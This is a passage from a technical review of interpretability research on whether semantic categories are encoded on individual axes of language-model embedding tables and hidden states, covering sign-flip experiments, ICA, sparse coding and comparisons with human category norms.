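The trained weights had the same signs as the feature on 91% to 98% of the kept coordinates. Nalagatla concludes that the classifier learned to count votes along the raw axes instead of finding a new direction. However, weights on hundreds of coordinates also define a direction, one not aligned with any single axis. If the coordinates are nearly uncorrelated, the best weight for each one depends mostly on how well it separates the category by itself. The same could be true after a rotation, so the match doesn't show that the raw axes are special.

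The low dependence between coordinates doesn't rule out sign patterns shared by the members of a category. Knowing one coordinate's sign gives at most 0.0036 bits of information about another's on average, out of a possible 1 bit. But a category with 50 members has almost no effect on an average over thousands of tokens, even if its members share dozens of signs.

The sign-flipping experiment tests how these patterns affect a model's output. While the model processes a prompt, the experiment reverses the signs of a category's coordinates in a late hidden state, keeping their sizes, and measures the change in the pre-softmax scores of that category's words. One control sets the same coordinates to their expected signs, and another reverses the signs of an equal number of random coordinates. The table gives the range over five categories: animals, numbers, colours, food and countries.

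| Model | Category's signs reversed | Signs forced to expected | Random signs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | −24.5 to −19.1 | +0.7 to +2.1 | −4.3 to −2.0 |
| Qwen 3.5-4B | −13.9 to −10.1 | −2.7 to +0.8 | −3.2 to 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | −7.2 to −1.9 | −1.6 to −0.2 | −3.9 to −1.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | −9.0 to +1.2 | −2.3 to +0.3 | −2.2 to 0.0 |

The effect is large in most cases, but it fails for animals in Mistral and for countries in Qwen3-32B. *The Signs Were Always There* summarises the controls as approximately zero, but some are not. For countries in Mistral, reversing random signs lowered the scores by 3.9, compared with 6.2 for reversing the category's signs.

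The controls also don't match the size of the intervention. Forcing coordinates to the expected signs changes little if most already have them. Reversing a value moves it by twice its size. Nalagatla describes a feature's coordinates as having large values, so reversing random coordinates probably moves the hidden state less. A third control partly addresses this by reversing another category's signs, except on coordinates the two categories share. This lowered the scores by 0.02 to 3.5, usually about as much as with random coordinates.

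In the first version, Nalagatla varied how many of a category's coordinates to reverse. Reversing small subsets had no effect, but scores began to fall past roughly 200 to 500 coordinates and kept falling as more were added. A few dozen signs may be enough to recognise an animal, but the model evidently uses many more, as we would expect from a distributed code.

This evidence comes from hidden states close to the output. In the 64-layer Qwen3-32B, reversing signs worked at layer 60 but not at layer 48, apparently because later layers recovered the information from the rest of the text. The experiment doesn't show how many coordinates of an input embedding matter to the model.

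### The choice of comparison tokens

Almost any group of English words is easy to separate from the rest of the vocabulary, so a feature that separates animal words in this way may have little to do with animals. If 2% of all tokens were common English nouns with a leading space, a score that perfectly separated these nouns from all other tokens, but didn't distinguish animals from other nouns, would have an AUC of 0.99 for animals.

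The scoring formula may even favour coordinates of this kind. In hidden states, a category's best coordinate has an average AUC of about 0.87, which requires at least 74% of the vocabulary to have the opposite sign from the anchors. A coordinate that separates animals from such a large majority could easily be separating English words in general from the rest of the vocabulary.

Nalagatla compares the categories with 100 sets of random tokens and finds that every category does better. But a random set mixes languages, scripts and fragments, so its members share neither a category nor a form. The comparison therefore shows that the anchors have something in common, but not what it is. Under the first version's procedure, models with random weights had a coordinate at 0.75 or above for at most 11 of the 175 categories, so training must create most of the structure. But training also teaches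 a model about script and frequency, so this control doesn't identify what the anchors share either.

Harder comparisons give better evidence. *The Signs Were Always There* compares related categories in the hidden states of Qwen 3.5-4B, such as animals with food and body parts, or weapons with vehicles. The AUCs ranged from 0.92 to 1.0 and averaged 0.977. These words are similar in language and form, so meaning probably accounts for much of the separation. No such test exists for the embedding matrix, where the main AUCs of 0.995 to 1.000 come from comparisons with the whole vocabulary.

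A suitable control for the embedding matrix would compare animals with other English nouns of similar frequency and length, written with the same capitalisation and spacing. These nouns would be the comparison set both for choosing the coordinates and for testing them on held-out animals. Another useful control would build features from random sets of English nouns. If these features also had an AUC near 0.99 against the whole vocabulary, the headline figures would be very weak evidence that the coordinates encode meaning.

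Counting signs could find categories in any set of axes, simply because the vectors in a category point in similar directions. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.3 have the same sign on about 60% of randomly chosen axes, compared with 50% for perpendicular vectors, and this difference is easy to detect over 2,560 axes. To test whether the raw coordinates matter, we could randomly rotate the embedding table and repeat the whole procedure. A clear drop in AUC after rotation would be evidence that training gives the stored axes a special role.

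Nalagatla reports neither control for the embedding matrix, and no other group appears to have replicated the results as of October 2026.

### Learned bits for "is a" relations

A researcher can also train a small network to produce bits with a chosen logical structure, instead of reading them from existing signs. *Controlling Logical Collapse in LLMs via Algebraic Ontology Projection over F2* (Miyashita, 2026) does this for relations such as "an eagle is a bird". A two-layer network converts a concept's hidden state into a list of zeros and ones. It learns from 42 pairs: 15 "is a" relations, 12 "has a" relations and 15 pairs of unrelated concepts. If A is a B, then A AND B should equal A, where AND keeps only the bits that are 1 in both. For example, if "eagle" is 0110 and "bird" is 1110, the result is 0110. This equals "eagle" but not "bird", so the bits encode that an eagle is a bird,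 but not the reverse.

The best result on unseen pairs was 93.33%, from an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 with an optimised prompt. Several model families reached 86.67%. These percentages correspond to 14/15 and 13/15, so the test may be very small. The rule also has a loophole, because a concept with only zeros counts as a member of every category. Miyashita says that specific concepts should have more active bits than general ones, but the rule requires the opposite, since every active bit of "eagle" must also be active in "bird". Each learned bit mixes many coordinates of a hidden state, so the result doesn't show that the raw coordinates, or the embedding matrix, contain such a code.

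## Changing the axes: independent components, sparse codes and the question of local meaning

The sign-reversal experiments suggest that a model uses hundreds of raw coordinates for one category, but the category could still be local on other axes. In the earlier example with four categories at the compass points, rotating back by 45 degrees restores the local code.

A rotation that makes any single category local is easy to find, because the first axis can point along whichever direction best separates that category from other tokens. It is harder to find one set of axes on which many categories are local, especially without a list of the categories.

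### How independent component analysis chooses axes

Independent component analysis (ICA) searches for such axes in three steps:

1. Centre the table.
2. Whiten it by rotating the rows to their principal components and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The coordinates are then uncorrelated, and the tokens have the same variance in every direction.
3. Rotate the whitened rows until the values along each axis are as far as possible from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve.

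The result is S = XAR, where X is the centred table, A whitens it and R is the final rotation.

The third step relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. If each row is a mixture of independent features, most directions combine small amounts of many features, so the values along them look Gaussian. The values along a direction that follows a single feature do not, typically because most tokens are near zero and a few have large values.

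Principal component analysis can't choose a rotation after whitening because it uses only variances and correlations. Every direction then has a variance of 1, and the coordinates stay uncorrelated under any rotation. ICA also uses the shape of the distribution. One measure of shape is *excess kurtosis*, the average fourth power of the centred values divided by the square of their variance, minus 3. It is 0 for a normal distribution and high for a distribution with a few extreme values.

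Suppose a table has 100 tokens. Two sit at each of the compass points (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and the other 92 belong to no category and sit at the origin:

| | Axes through the categories | Axes rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Variance on each axis | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Correlation between the axes | 0 | 0 |
| Excess kurtosis on each axis | 22 | 9.5 |

Principal components can't distinguish the two sets of axes, whereas ICA picks the first, on which each category is local.

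The result depends on the 92 tokens at the origin. If every token belonged to one of the four categories, the excess kurtosis would be −1 on the first axes and −2 on the rotated ones. ICA would then select the rotated axes, on which each category is a combination of two independent signs. ICA therefore tends to make a category local only if the category is rare.

Most semantic categories are rare in this sense. A score that is 1 for twelve months and 0 for the rest of a 50,000-token vocabulary has an excess kurtosis of about 4,160. A score that marks half the vocabulary has −2, and one that marks about 21% has 0. Whitening also removes the handicap that small categories have in SVD, where the directions with the most spread come first. The drawback is that a single odd token can attract an axis too, since a score that marks only one token in 50,000 has an excess kurtosis of nearly 50,000.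 (ICA programs often use measures that are less sensitive to extreme values, so these numbers only illustrate the tendency.)

### Word vectors on independent axes

A few earlier studies had applied ICA to word vectors, but Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, tested it much more widely. They began with 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on text8, a sample of Wikipedia, and labelled each ICA axis with its highest-scoring word. "Ferrari" had large values on the axes [cars] and [italian], and "kurosawa" on [film] and [japanese].

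One test compared ICA with other methods by adding an unrelated word to the top five words on an axis. For example, "hamster" is easy to spot among "windows", "microsoft", "linux", "unix" and "os". The score rises as the unrelated word stands out more. It averaged 1.57 for ICA, 1.13 for principal components and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method that is also meant to concentrate values on few axes.

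They then tested how few axes a word needs by keeping each word's k largest values and setting the rest to zero, with k between 1 and 300. ICA performed best on average across 14 analogy tasks and six word-similarity tasks. The kept axes differ from word to word, so the test shows that each word's vector is concentrated on a few axes, but not that each category has its own axis.

If ICA finds real features of meaning, it should find similar axes in different languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran it separately on fastText vectors for 50,000 words in each of seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. ICA returns its axes in no particular order, so the researchers matched an English axis with a Spanish one, for example, when words that scored high on the first tended to have translations that scored high on the second. The matched axes included first names, ships and the sea, countries,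 plants and meals. Principal components matched in the same way corresponded much less closely across languages.

They also matched fastText's axes with the axes of 100,000 token vectors that BERT, an early transformer, had computed in context, and with the axes of several image models. They linked the images to words through the names of the image classes.

Yamagiwa and colleagues call the axes nearly universal, but their translation test gives a more modest picture. For each English word, it checks whether the nearest vector in the other language belongs to the correct translation. The table gives the average accuracy over five languages, before and after each language's vectors undergo a different random rotation and stretching:

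| Method | Original vectors | Randomly transformed vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear map, fitted to translation pairs | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best rotation, fitted to translation pairs | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA with matched axes | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| Principal components with matched axes | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA does far better than chance with tens of thousands of candidate words, but the fitted maps show that the languages share much more structure than the matched axes capture.

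The random transformation hardly affects ICA because whitening undoes any stretching, and the last step then searches for the same non-Gaussian directions. ICA's axes therefore depend on the arrangement of the tokens, not on the original coordinates, so a clean set of independent components is no evidence that the raw coordinates have meaning.

### Components that are not fully independent

ICA assumes that each vector is a sum of independent parts, but language doesn't satisfy this assumption. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence that remains in 300-dimensional word2vec vectors. For each pair of components, they squared each word's two values, multiplied the squares and averaged the products over all words. The result is 1 if the components are independent and higher if words with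 an extreme value on one tend to have an extreme value on the other.

The pair of components for dishes ("sauce", "fried") and beer ("ale", "brewing") scored 1.93, while the pair for dishes and for scholars and statesmen scored 0.99. Some words belong to both components in a dependent pair. For example, "ribose" and "deoxyribose" contributed heavily to the link between a component for DNA and proteins and one for acids.

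Oyama and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini the top words of a component and asked which of two other components was more closely related to it. The model chose the component most strongly dependent on the first in 69% of comparisons and a weakly dependent one in 27%. When the fifth most dependent component replaced the most dependent one, the model chose the fifth in 56.5% of comparisons and the weakly dependent one in 40.5%.

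The remaining dependence between components partly reflects the hierarchy of categories. When the researchers linked the most dependent components into a tree, the components for spacecraft, aircraft and ships were neighbours. The category of ships is therefore nearly local on these axes, but the broader category of vehicles needs at least three of them. No single rotation can make every level of a hierarchy local, because there are more categories than axes and the broad categories overlap with the narrow ones.

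### Independent components of current input tables

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) applied ICA to the hidden states and input embedding tables of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, whose tables have between 50,257 and 256,000 rows. Standard ICA programs often fail to converge on data of this kind, so Liu and Han first scaled every row to length 1. They also accepted a result once 95% of the components had stabilised, and searched for fewer components if fewer did.

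Liu and Han then listed the strongest components for familiar words. In Qwen's table, "king" and "queen" share a component that they label "Royal". "Queen" also scores high on "Woman, Female" and "Letter Q", and "king" on "Letter K". "Actor" and "actress" share components for acting and film, and "actress" also has the female component. The female words in these pairs have a prominent gender component more consistently than the male ones. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's would hide this asymmetry.

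"Brother" and "sister" score high on components for friends, for sons and daughters, and for parents, but none of their strongest components is for siblings. So even on ICA's axes, a category as simple as siblings can be spread across several components.

An ambiguous word can have several components, but they may not cover all its senses. The five strongest components for "bank" in GPT-2's embedding table include "Bank, Mortgage", "A Room or Place", "Group, Team" and "Letter B", and none of the labelled ones concerns rivers. Components for water appear after the first layer, once the model has processed the surrounding sentence.

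The letter components show that ICA doesn't favour meaning over spelling, since tokens that begin with Q are also a small group with unusual values. In hidden states, components with higher kurtosis tended to depend on less context, with correlations of −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models. Many of the components with the highest kurtosis respond to a particular token or short phrase.

Liu and Han also had annotators interpret 150 randomly chosen components. The annotators labeled 127 of them with high confidence. A second expert tested those labels with new prompts and fully supported 121. This is a better method than showing selected examples. However, the sample covers all layers, so if each layer contributed about equally, only a few of the components came from embedding tables.

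The decompositions of "king" and "queen" also show only which axes rank highest for a chosen word. To test whether "Woman, Female" is local, we would need the axis's AUC for separating female words from other English nouns of similar frequency. Scaling also stretches the short rows of reserved and barely trained tokens to full length, so if these rows point in similar directions, ICA may assign axes to them.

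### More axes than coordinates

ICA can find at most d components in a table of width d. Sparse coding removes this limit by approximating the table as X ≈ CD, where D contains K axes, with K larger than d, and C gives each word's values on them. It keeps the error small while forcing most entries of C to be zero. The axes can't all be perpendicular, because there are more of them than dimensions.

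In 2015, Manaal Faruqui and colleagues used sparse coding to turn ordinary word vectors into longer vectors whose entries are mostly zero. In 2018, Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied sparse coding to ambiguous words. They argued that the vector of such a word is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors for its senses, and that the method can recover those senses as separate axes.

Suppose an embedding table has two coordinates and three categories, with money at (1, 0), rivers at (−0.5, 0.87) and animals at (−0.5, −0.87). Rotating the two axes cannot give each category its own axis, but a sparse code with three axes can. If "bank" is the sum of money and rivers, it sits at (0.5, 0.87), and the code can represent it using only the money and rivers axes.

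That point is also directly opposite the animal direction. If the code allows negative values, it can describe "bank" with a single axis as "minus one animal", which is sparser but makes no sense as a meaning. Allowing only positive values would fix this example. When there are more axes than coordinates, the same vector has many possible codes, so the choice of penalty partly determines which senses a word appears to have. With hundreds of dimensions, axes can be nearly perpendicular, so such collisions should be weaker.

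Sparse autoencoders apply the same idea to the hidden states of language models, but training them at scale takes a lot of computing power. According to Liu and Han, the Gemma Scope collection took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, so they propose ICA as a first look that requires less computation.

Another approach makes the raw coordinates local from the start. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) assigned each coordinate a group of words from Roget's Thesaurus. They trained word vectors with GloVe, a method based on co-occurrence counts, and added a term that rewards the words in a group for having large values on its coordinate. Related words outside the group also gained larger values on that coordinate, and the vectors did as well as ordinary ones on similarity and analogy tests.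 Useful vectors can therefore have a partly local code in their raw coordinates, but ordinary training lacks the added term that produced it here.

### Separating meaning from spelling

A method can also look for a subspace that contains one kind of information, rather than an axis for each category. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (Feucht, Wallace and Bau, 2025) uses the attention heads of Llama-2-7b to find such subspaces in the model. An attention head copies information from one position in a text to another, and two of its weight matrices, V and O, determine what it copies. Multiplying a hidden state by their product, OV, gives the information the head would pass on.

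*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), an earlier paper by the same researchers and Eric Todd, had distinguished *token induction heads*, which copy exact tokens, from *concept induction heads*, which copy meanings. The researchers identified concept heads by their ability to copy concepts that span several tokens. Feucht and colleagues summed the OV matrices of the 80 strongest concept heads to get a "concept lens", and did the same with token heads to get a "token lens".

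They tested the lenses on analogies. To get a vector for "Athens", they ran the model on "She travelled to Athens" and took the hidden state at the last token. They then computed Athens − Greece + China and checked whether "Beijing" was the nearest of all the words in the task. For capital cities, accuracy was 47% with the raw hidden states and 80% with the concept lens. For changes in a word's form, such as code to coding and dance to dancing, the token lens raised accuracy from about 30% to about 80%.

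Each lens helped mainly with its own kind of task. Plural nouns worked with both lenses, but plural verbs worked only with the token lens, perhaps because a plural noun differs from its singular in meaning as well as spelling. A control that combined all attention heads did worse than the better of the two lenses on most tasks.

Each lens stretches some directions more than others but removes none, since it has 4,096 non-zero singular values, as many as the model's width. Keeping only the 256 largest singular values didn't reduce the accuracy, though, so one-sixteenth of the dimensions is enough for these analogies. Within that subspace, the representation of a capital city can still be spread across many dimensions.

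These results concern hidden states, which the heads receive after several layers of processing. To test whether the same matrices would separate meaning from spelling in the input embedding table, one could multiply its rows by them.

### Testing whether a code is local

Şenel and colleagues describe an earlier result that seems to make rotation pointless. If interpretability means how tightly words cluster along individual coordinates, then rotating the vectors cannot increase the total, only redistribute it. The compass example shows why something like this should hold. Before the rotation, categories A and C differ by 2 on one axis and 0 on the other. Afterwards they differ by 1.41 on both, and the squared differences still add up to 4.

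Rotation can still concentrate a difference on fewer axes, which is exactly what distinguishes a local code from a distributed one. There are three common ways to measure it:

| Test | Expected for a local code | Expected for a distributed code |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the best coordinate with the full set | Little difference | The full set does much better |
| Measure how concentrated a classifier's weights are, then rotate the axes randomly | High concentration that the rotation destroys | Low concentration that hardly changes |
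| Remove the few strongest coordinates | The category disappears | The category remains |

Raw coordinates look distributed on the first test. In *The Signs Were Always There*, the best single sign separates a category much less well than the category's whole set of signs does. A comparison with rotated axes is still needed, because even in a distributed code some of the thousands of coordinates will match a category fairly well by chance.

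In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the hidden states of 12 language models from six families. For each target, such as ratings of how strongly people associate a word with each of the senses, they picked the coordinate with the highest correlation on one set of words and measured its correlation on another. They repeated this after random rotations, then after a rotation optimised to give the best match.

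The raw coordinates did slightly better than randomly rotated ones, with correlations higher on average by 0.054 for sensory ratings, 0.032 for emotional ratings and 0.046 for category membership. The category test used phrases such as "caterpillars, and other insects" and "caterpillars, and other gems", and two of the 12 models showed no advantage on it. The optimised rotation did much better than the raw coordinates for every model, with an average correlation of 0.59 on category membership. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the raw axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available.

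A single rotation worked about as well for all the linguistic tests together as a separate rotation for each. But these tests have only 23 targets in total, far fewer than the 768 coordinates in even the narrowest models, so the result doesn't show that thousands of categories could each have an axis at the same time.

De Varda and colleagues also ran the second test, training linear classifiers to read linguistic features from the hidden states and measuring the kurtosis of the weights. In all 12 models, the weights were more concentrated when the classifiers used the raw coordinates than when they used randomly rotated ones. By this standard, the raw code is somewhat local, although the first test shows that one coordinate is far from enough.

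Liu and Han ran a variant of the first test on ICA's axes, using a few coordinates instead of one. They selected the components that best distinguished a class of documents and trained a classifier on those alone. ICA consistently beat principal components and was competitive with sparse autoencoders, which have many more features to choose from.

The third test can measure either whether a few coordinates are sufficient or whether they are necessary. If ten coordinates each identify the months perfectly, any one of them is enough to recognise a month, yet removing any one changes nothing. Yamagiwa and colleagues kept a few ICA components and removed the rest to test whether a few are sufficient for a word's meaning. *The Signs Were Always There* used sign reversals to test whether the model depends on particular raw coordinates, and found that small sets were dispensable. The first result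 supports a code concentrated on a few ICA axes, and the second supports a distributed code on the raw axes. The results don't conflict, because the two studies used different axes and tested different properties.

An independent component can also lie almost entirely on one or two raw coordinates. This is visible in the matrix that converts raw coordinates to ICA components, where the component's weights on all other coordinates are close to zero. *Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* (2026) reports such cases in llama-embed-nemotron-8b, a model that produces one vector for a whole text. It traces Finnish translation and Japanese question-answering each to one or two of the model's dimensions. These signals concern language and task type, so they don't show that ordinary semantic categories are equally concentrated.

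Anyone who claims that a category is local has to specify the axes, because a category such as ships can be local on ICA's axes but distributed over the raw coordinates of the same embedding matrix.

### Why training might favour the raw axes

Zhao and Thrampoulidis's theory gives no reason to prefer one set of axes over another, and Gaussian starting values have no preferred axes either. Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry, since rotating the whole problem rotates every step.

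Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, breaks the symmetry by scaling the update for each number separately. Suppose the gradient for a token's row is (3, 1). Ignoring the minus sign and the step size, plain gradient descent moves the row along (3, 1). Adam's first step divides each entry by its own size, so it moves the row along (1, 1). If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). In the original axes, that step is (1.41, 0), which is a different direction from Adam's step without the rotation. The choice of axes therefore affects what the model learns, although this alone doesn't show that coordinates become meaningful.

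De Varda and colleagues suggest how individual coordinates of the hidden state might come to carry meaning. Within a feed-forward layer, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons have a special role. The layer's output weights determine how much each neuron contributes to each coordinate, and the Adam optimizer scales the updates to these weights one by one. If a coordinate receives most of its input from a few neurons, it may respond to the same things they do. They cite earlier work that attributes special axes in hidden states to Adam, but they didn't test this explanation.

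Their training experiment shows that most of the effect is learned. They compared pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, in five sizes up to 410 million parameters. They matched each coordinate in one model with the most similar coordinate in the other. The average advantage of raw coordinates over randomly rotated ones was only 0.003 at the start of training, which could be chance, and rose to 0.014 by the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. In the much larger Pythia 12B, by contrast, the embedding tables' match with human judgements peaked early in training. Categories may therefore form first and become slightly more aligned with the stored axes later.

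De Varda and colleagues left the embedding layer out of their analysis, and the reasons for special axes may be weaker there. No feed-forward layer writes to an input table, so its coordinates can't inherit the behaviour of neurons directly. But Adam updates the rows coordinate by coordinate, and later layers that rely on particular coordinates could influence the rows through the gradient. In many models, learned weights also rescale each coordinate separately before the first layer uses it and before the output table is applied. To show how much the optimiser contributes, one could train two small models from the same starting values, one with Adam and one with plain gradient descent, and then rotate both tables.

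## Comparison with human categories and ratings

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the categories themselves, either by drawing up lists of animals and currencies or by looking at a group of tokens and deciding what it had in common. Psychologists have collected more independent standards. Some ask people which words belong to a category such as "bird" and how good an example each one is, while others ask people to rate words on scales such as kind to cruel. Embedding tables match the category judgments weakly and the ratings fairly well, so the two results seem to contradict each other.

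### Category norms from the 1970s

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani and colleagues (2026) used data from Eleanor Rosch's studies of 1973 and 1975 and from a 1978 study by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg. The three datasets contain about a thousand items, mostly concrete nouns. Rosch asked American students to rate *typicality*, or how good an example of its category an item is. The students rated a chair as an excellent example of furniture and a telephone as a very poor one. McCloskey and Glucksberg instead asked whether items belonged to a category. People disagreed about many borderline cases, and some changed their answers when asked again a month later, so no clustering could match everyone's judgements.

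The norms are also old and come from one culture. In 1975, a telephone was a landline, but current models learn the word largely from text written since then. Some of the mismatch between models and norms may therefore come from changes in the world.

Shani and colleagues tested more than 40 models. Most were decoders, which predict each token from the text before it. Others, such as BERT, were encoders, which learn to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The main comparison uses vectors from the input embedding table. The latest version of the paper adds results from hidden states, usually from the layer that best matches the human categories.

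### Matching clusters to categories

Shani and colleagues ran k-means on the items' vectors, with as many clusters as the norms have categories. They then measured how much a word's cluster reveals about its category. This quantity, the mutual information I, is rarely zero even for random clusters, because a few words end up together by luck. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for that:

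AMI = (I − E) / (H − E).

E is the average of I for random clusters of the same sizes. H is the average of the number of bits needed to specify a word's cluster and the number needed to specify its category. A perfect match scores 1, and random clusters score 0 on average.

Suppose k-means divides 40 birds and 40 pieces of furniture into two clusters of 40:

| Birds in cluster 1 | Furniture in cluster 1 | I (bits) | AMI |
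|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 10 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| 24 | 16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.00 | −0.01 |

The next table gives results for some of the embedding matrices. The AMI column gives the average score across the three datasets, and the last two columns give correlations with human typicality ratings.

| Model | Type | Tokens per item | AMI | Typicality (1975) | Typicality (1978) |
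|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | Encoder | 1.65 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| RoBERTa-large | Encoder | 2.30 | 0.14 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| DeBERTa-large | Encoder | 2.30 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Decoder | 1.65 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Decoder | 1.65 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | Decoder | 2.19 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3 70B | Decoder | 2.19 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
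| Word2vec | Word vectors | – | – | 0.35 | 0.44 |

In the example with birds and furniture, BERT's score would mean about three-quarters of the words were in the right cluster, and Llama 3 70B's score would mean about 60% were. The real datasets have more than two categories, so these percentages are only a rough guide. Shani and colleagues conclude that all the models agree with human categories better than chance. This may be true on average, but Qwen2.5-0.5B scored −0.02 on the 1975 norms. The paper also reports negative values for normalised mutual information, which can't be negative, so at least that column must contain an error.

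These scores are surprisingly low next to the AUCs of 0.995 or more that Nalagatla reports for categories in the embedding matrices of Gemma and Qwen. But Nalagatla's method uses labelled examples to choose the relevant coordinates, and it compares each category with the whole vocabulary. K-means uses no labels, and here it has to separate categories of concrete nouns from one another. If the items differ more in frequency than in category, it may separate common words from rare ones.

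The number of clusters also affects the result. If k-means split the 80 words into four clusters of 20, two of birds and two of furniture, no cluster would mix the categories, but the AMI would be only 0.66. With two clusters, k-means might divide the words by frequency and miss the categories completely. Setting the number of clusters to the number of human categories is a reasonable convention, but it assumes that the broadest divisions in the embedding table match those categories. K-means also assigns each word to only one cluster, although a knife can be both a tool and a weapon.

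### Encoders, model size and split words

BERT-large has 340 million parameters, but its token embedding matrix matched the human categories better than the matrices of decoder models 200 times its size. Shani and colleagues found no general advantage for larger models in English. In Spanish, Italian, German and Russian, larger models did better when the researchers used each model's best layer, perhaps because the smaller models were trained on too little text in those languages.

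They suggest that encoders do better because understanding and generating text rely on different mechanisms. To reduce the influence of training data, they compared T5, which contains an encoder, with three decoder families trained on roughly similar text. T5 still did better, but they acknowledge that other differences between the models could explain this.

The models also differ in how their tokenizers split the items. The vector for a split item combines the rows of its pieces, which may have little to do with the item's meaning. BERT and Gemma use 1.65 tokens per item on average, compared with 2.19 for Llama and Qwen. This may partly explain why Gemma 2 does better than Llama 3, but it can't explain why RoBERTa and DeBERTa do well, since they use 2.30. Shani and colleagues argue that tokenizers are not the main cause because most of their vocabularies overlap substantially, but two tokenizers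 with similar vocabularies may still split a particular item differently. Repeating the comparison on items that every model stores as one token would avoid this problem.

Another possible reason is that the three encoders and Gemma 2 use the same table for input and output, whereas Llama 3 8B and 70B have separate tables. Sharing a table may help because the input rows are then also used to predict words. The evidence is mixed, since Qwen2-7B has separate tables and averages an AMI of 0.08, while Qwen2.5-0.5B has a shared table and averages only 0.02.

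### Typicality

Shani and colleagues tested whether the tables reflect typicality by measuring the cosine similarity between each item and the name of its category, such as "robin" and "bird". They correlated these similarities with the human ratings using Spearman's ρ, which compares only the order of the items. On the 1975 norms, the correlations were 0.03 to 0.16 for the decoders' tables and −0.06 to 0.19 for hidden states from each model's best layer for categories.

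Models that recover category membership better also don't always match human typicality ratings better. Llama 3 70B has one of the lowest AMIs but a higher typicality correlation than RoBERTa-large, whose AMI is seven times as high.

Word2vec matched the 1975 and 1978 norms better than any language model's embedding matrix did. It learned only from text, so text evidently contains information about typicality, and learning from text instead of experience can't by itself explain the decoders' weak results. A more likely reason is that word2vec has to store everything it learns about a word in that word's vector, while a language model can store some of it in later layers.

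The similarity between an item and its category name may also be a poor measure of typicality. "Chair" often follows "a", but "furniture" doesn't, so an embedding matrix that reflects which words can follow the same contexts would separate them for grammatical reasons. The results captions instead describe the measure as the similarity between an item and the centre of its cluster. That would avoid the grammatical problem, but it is unclear which version produced the numbers.

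### Do models compress categories more than people do?

Shani and colleagues also argue that language models represent categories more efficiently than people, at the expense of detail. They score a grouping by adding its complexity to its distortion:

L = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c + β (1/N) Σ n_c σ_c².

N is the number of items, n_c is the number in group c, and σ_c² is the average squared distance of that group's members from their centre. The first two terms give how many bits of information a word's group provides about which word it is. The last term is larger when the members of a group are far apart, and β, which is set to 1, determines the weight of this term. A lower L means a better trade-off between the number of bits and the spread within groups.

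Suppose four words lie on a line, with "robin" at 0, "sparrow" at 1, "chair" at 5 and "table" at 6:

| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow; chair and table | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Each word alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All four together | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Robin and chair; sparrow and table | 1 | 6.25 | 7.25 |

Groups found by k-means had lower values of L than human categories in almost every comparison. They also had lower entropy, another measure of how varied the members of a group are. Shani and colleagues conclude that models are biased towards statistical compactness, whereas people keep "inefficient" categories because these are more useful in a complex world.

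K-means minimises the distortion term of L. People provide only lists of members, so the distortion of a human category must also be calculated from the model's vectors. With the same number of groups, no human grouping can have less distortion than the best possible k-means solution. The complexity terms may differ slightly, but human categories will nearly always have a higher L unless they match the clusters. The higher L therefore mostly confirms that the groupings differ, which AMI already showed. If we instead placed the words according to human similarity ratings and calculated L from those positions, the human categories might well be more efficient.

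The score also depends on the scale of the vectors, because it adds bits to squared distances. If we divide the positions in the example by 10, putting all four words in one group becomes the best option, with an L of 0.065 compared with 1.0025 for the two natural pairs. Differences in L between models are therefore hard to interpret unless their vectors have a common scale. In 13 instruction-tuned models, L had no significant correlation with scores on the MMLU knowledge test (r = −0.20). Gemma 2 9B had the worst L of the 13 and the highest MMLU score.

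Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, take nearly the opposite view of human categories. They treat efficient compression as the principle behind these categories and argue that similar ones can emerge in language models through the same principle. Whether human categories look efficient depends on which differences between things are counted as important, and the model's embedding table is only one possible basis for deciding that.

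### The lookup-table objection

Critics of this kind of study object that an embedding table only looks up a vector for each token and is not itself a language model. Researchers who read the table never run the attention layers that combine words into sentences. These critics argue that the table therefore can't show how a model understands anything, and that it makes little sense to compare tables by the size of the whole model.

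Llama 3 70B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and an embedding width of 8,192, so its input table contains about 1.05 billion numbers, or 1.5% of the model's parameters. A low adjusted mutual information (AMI) score for this table doesn't mean that the other 98.5% can't distinguish birds from furniture.

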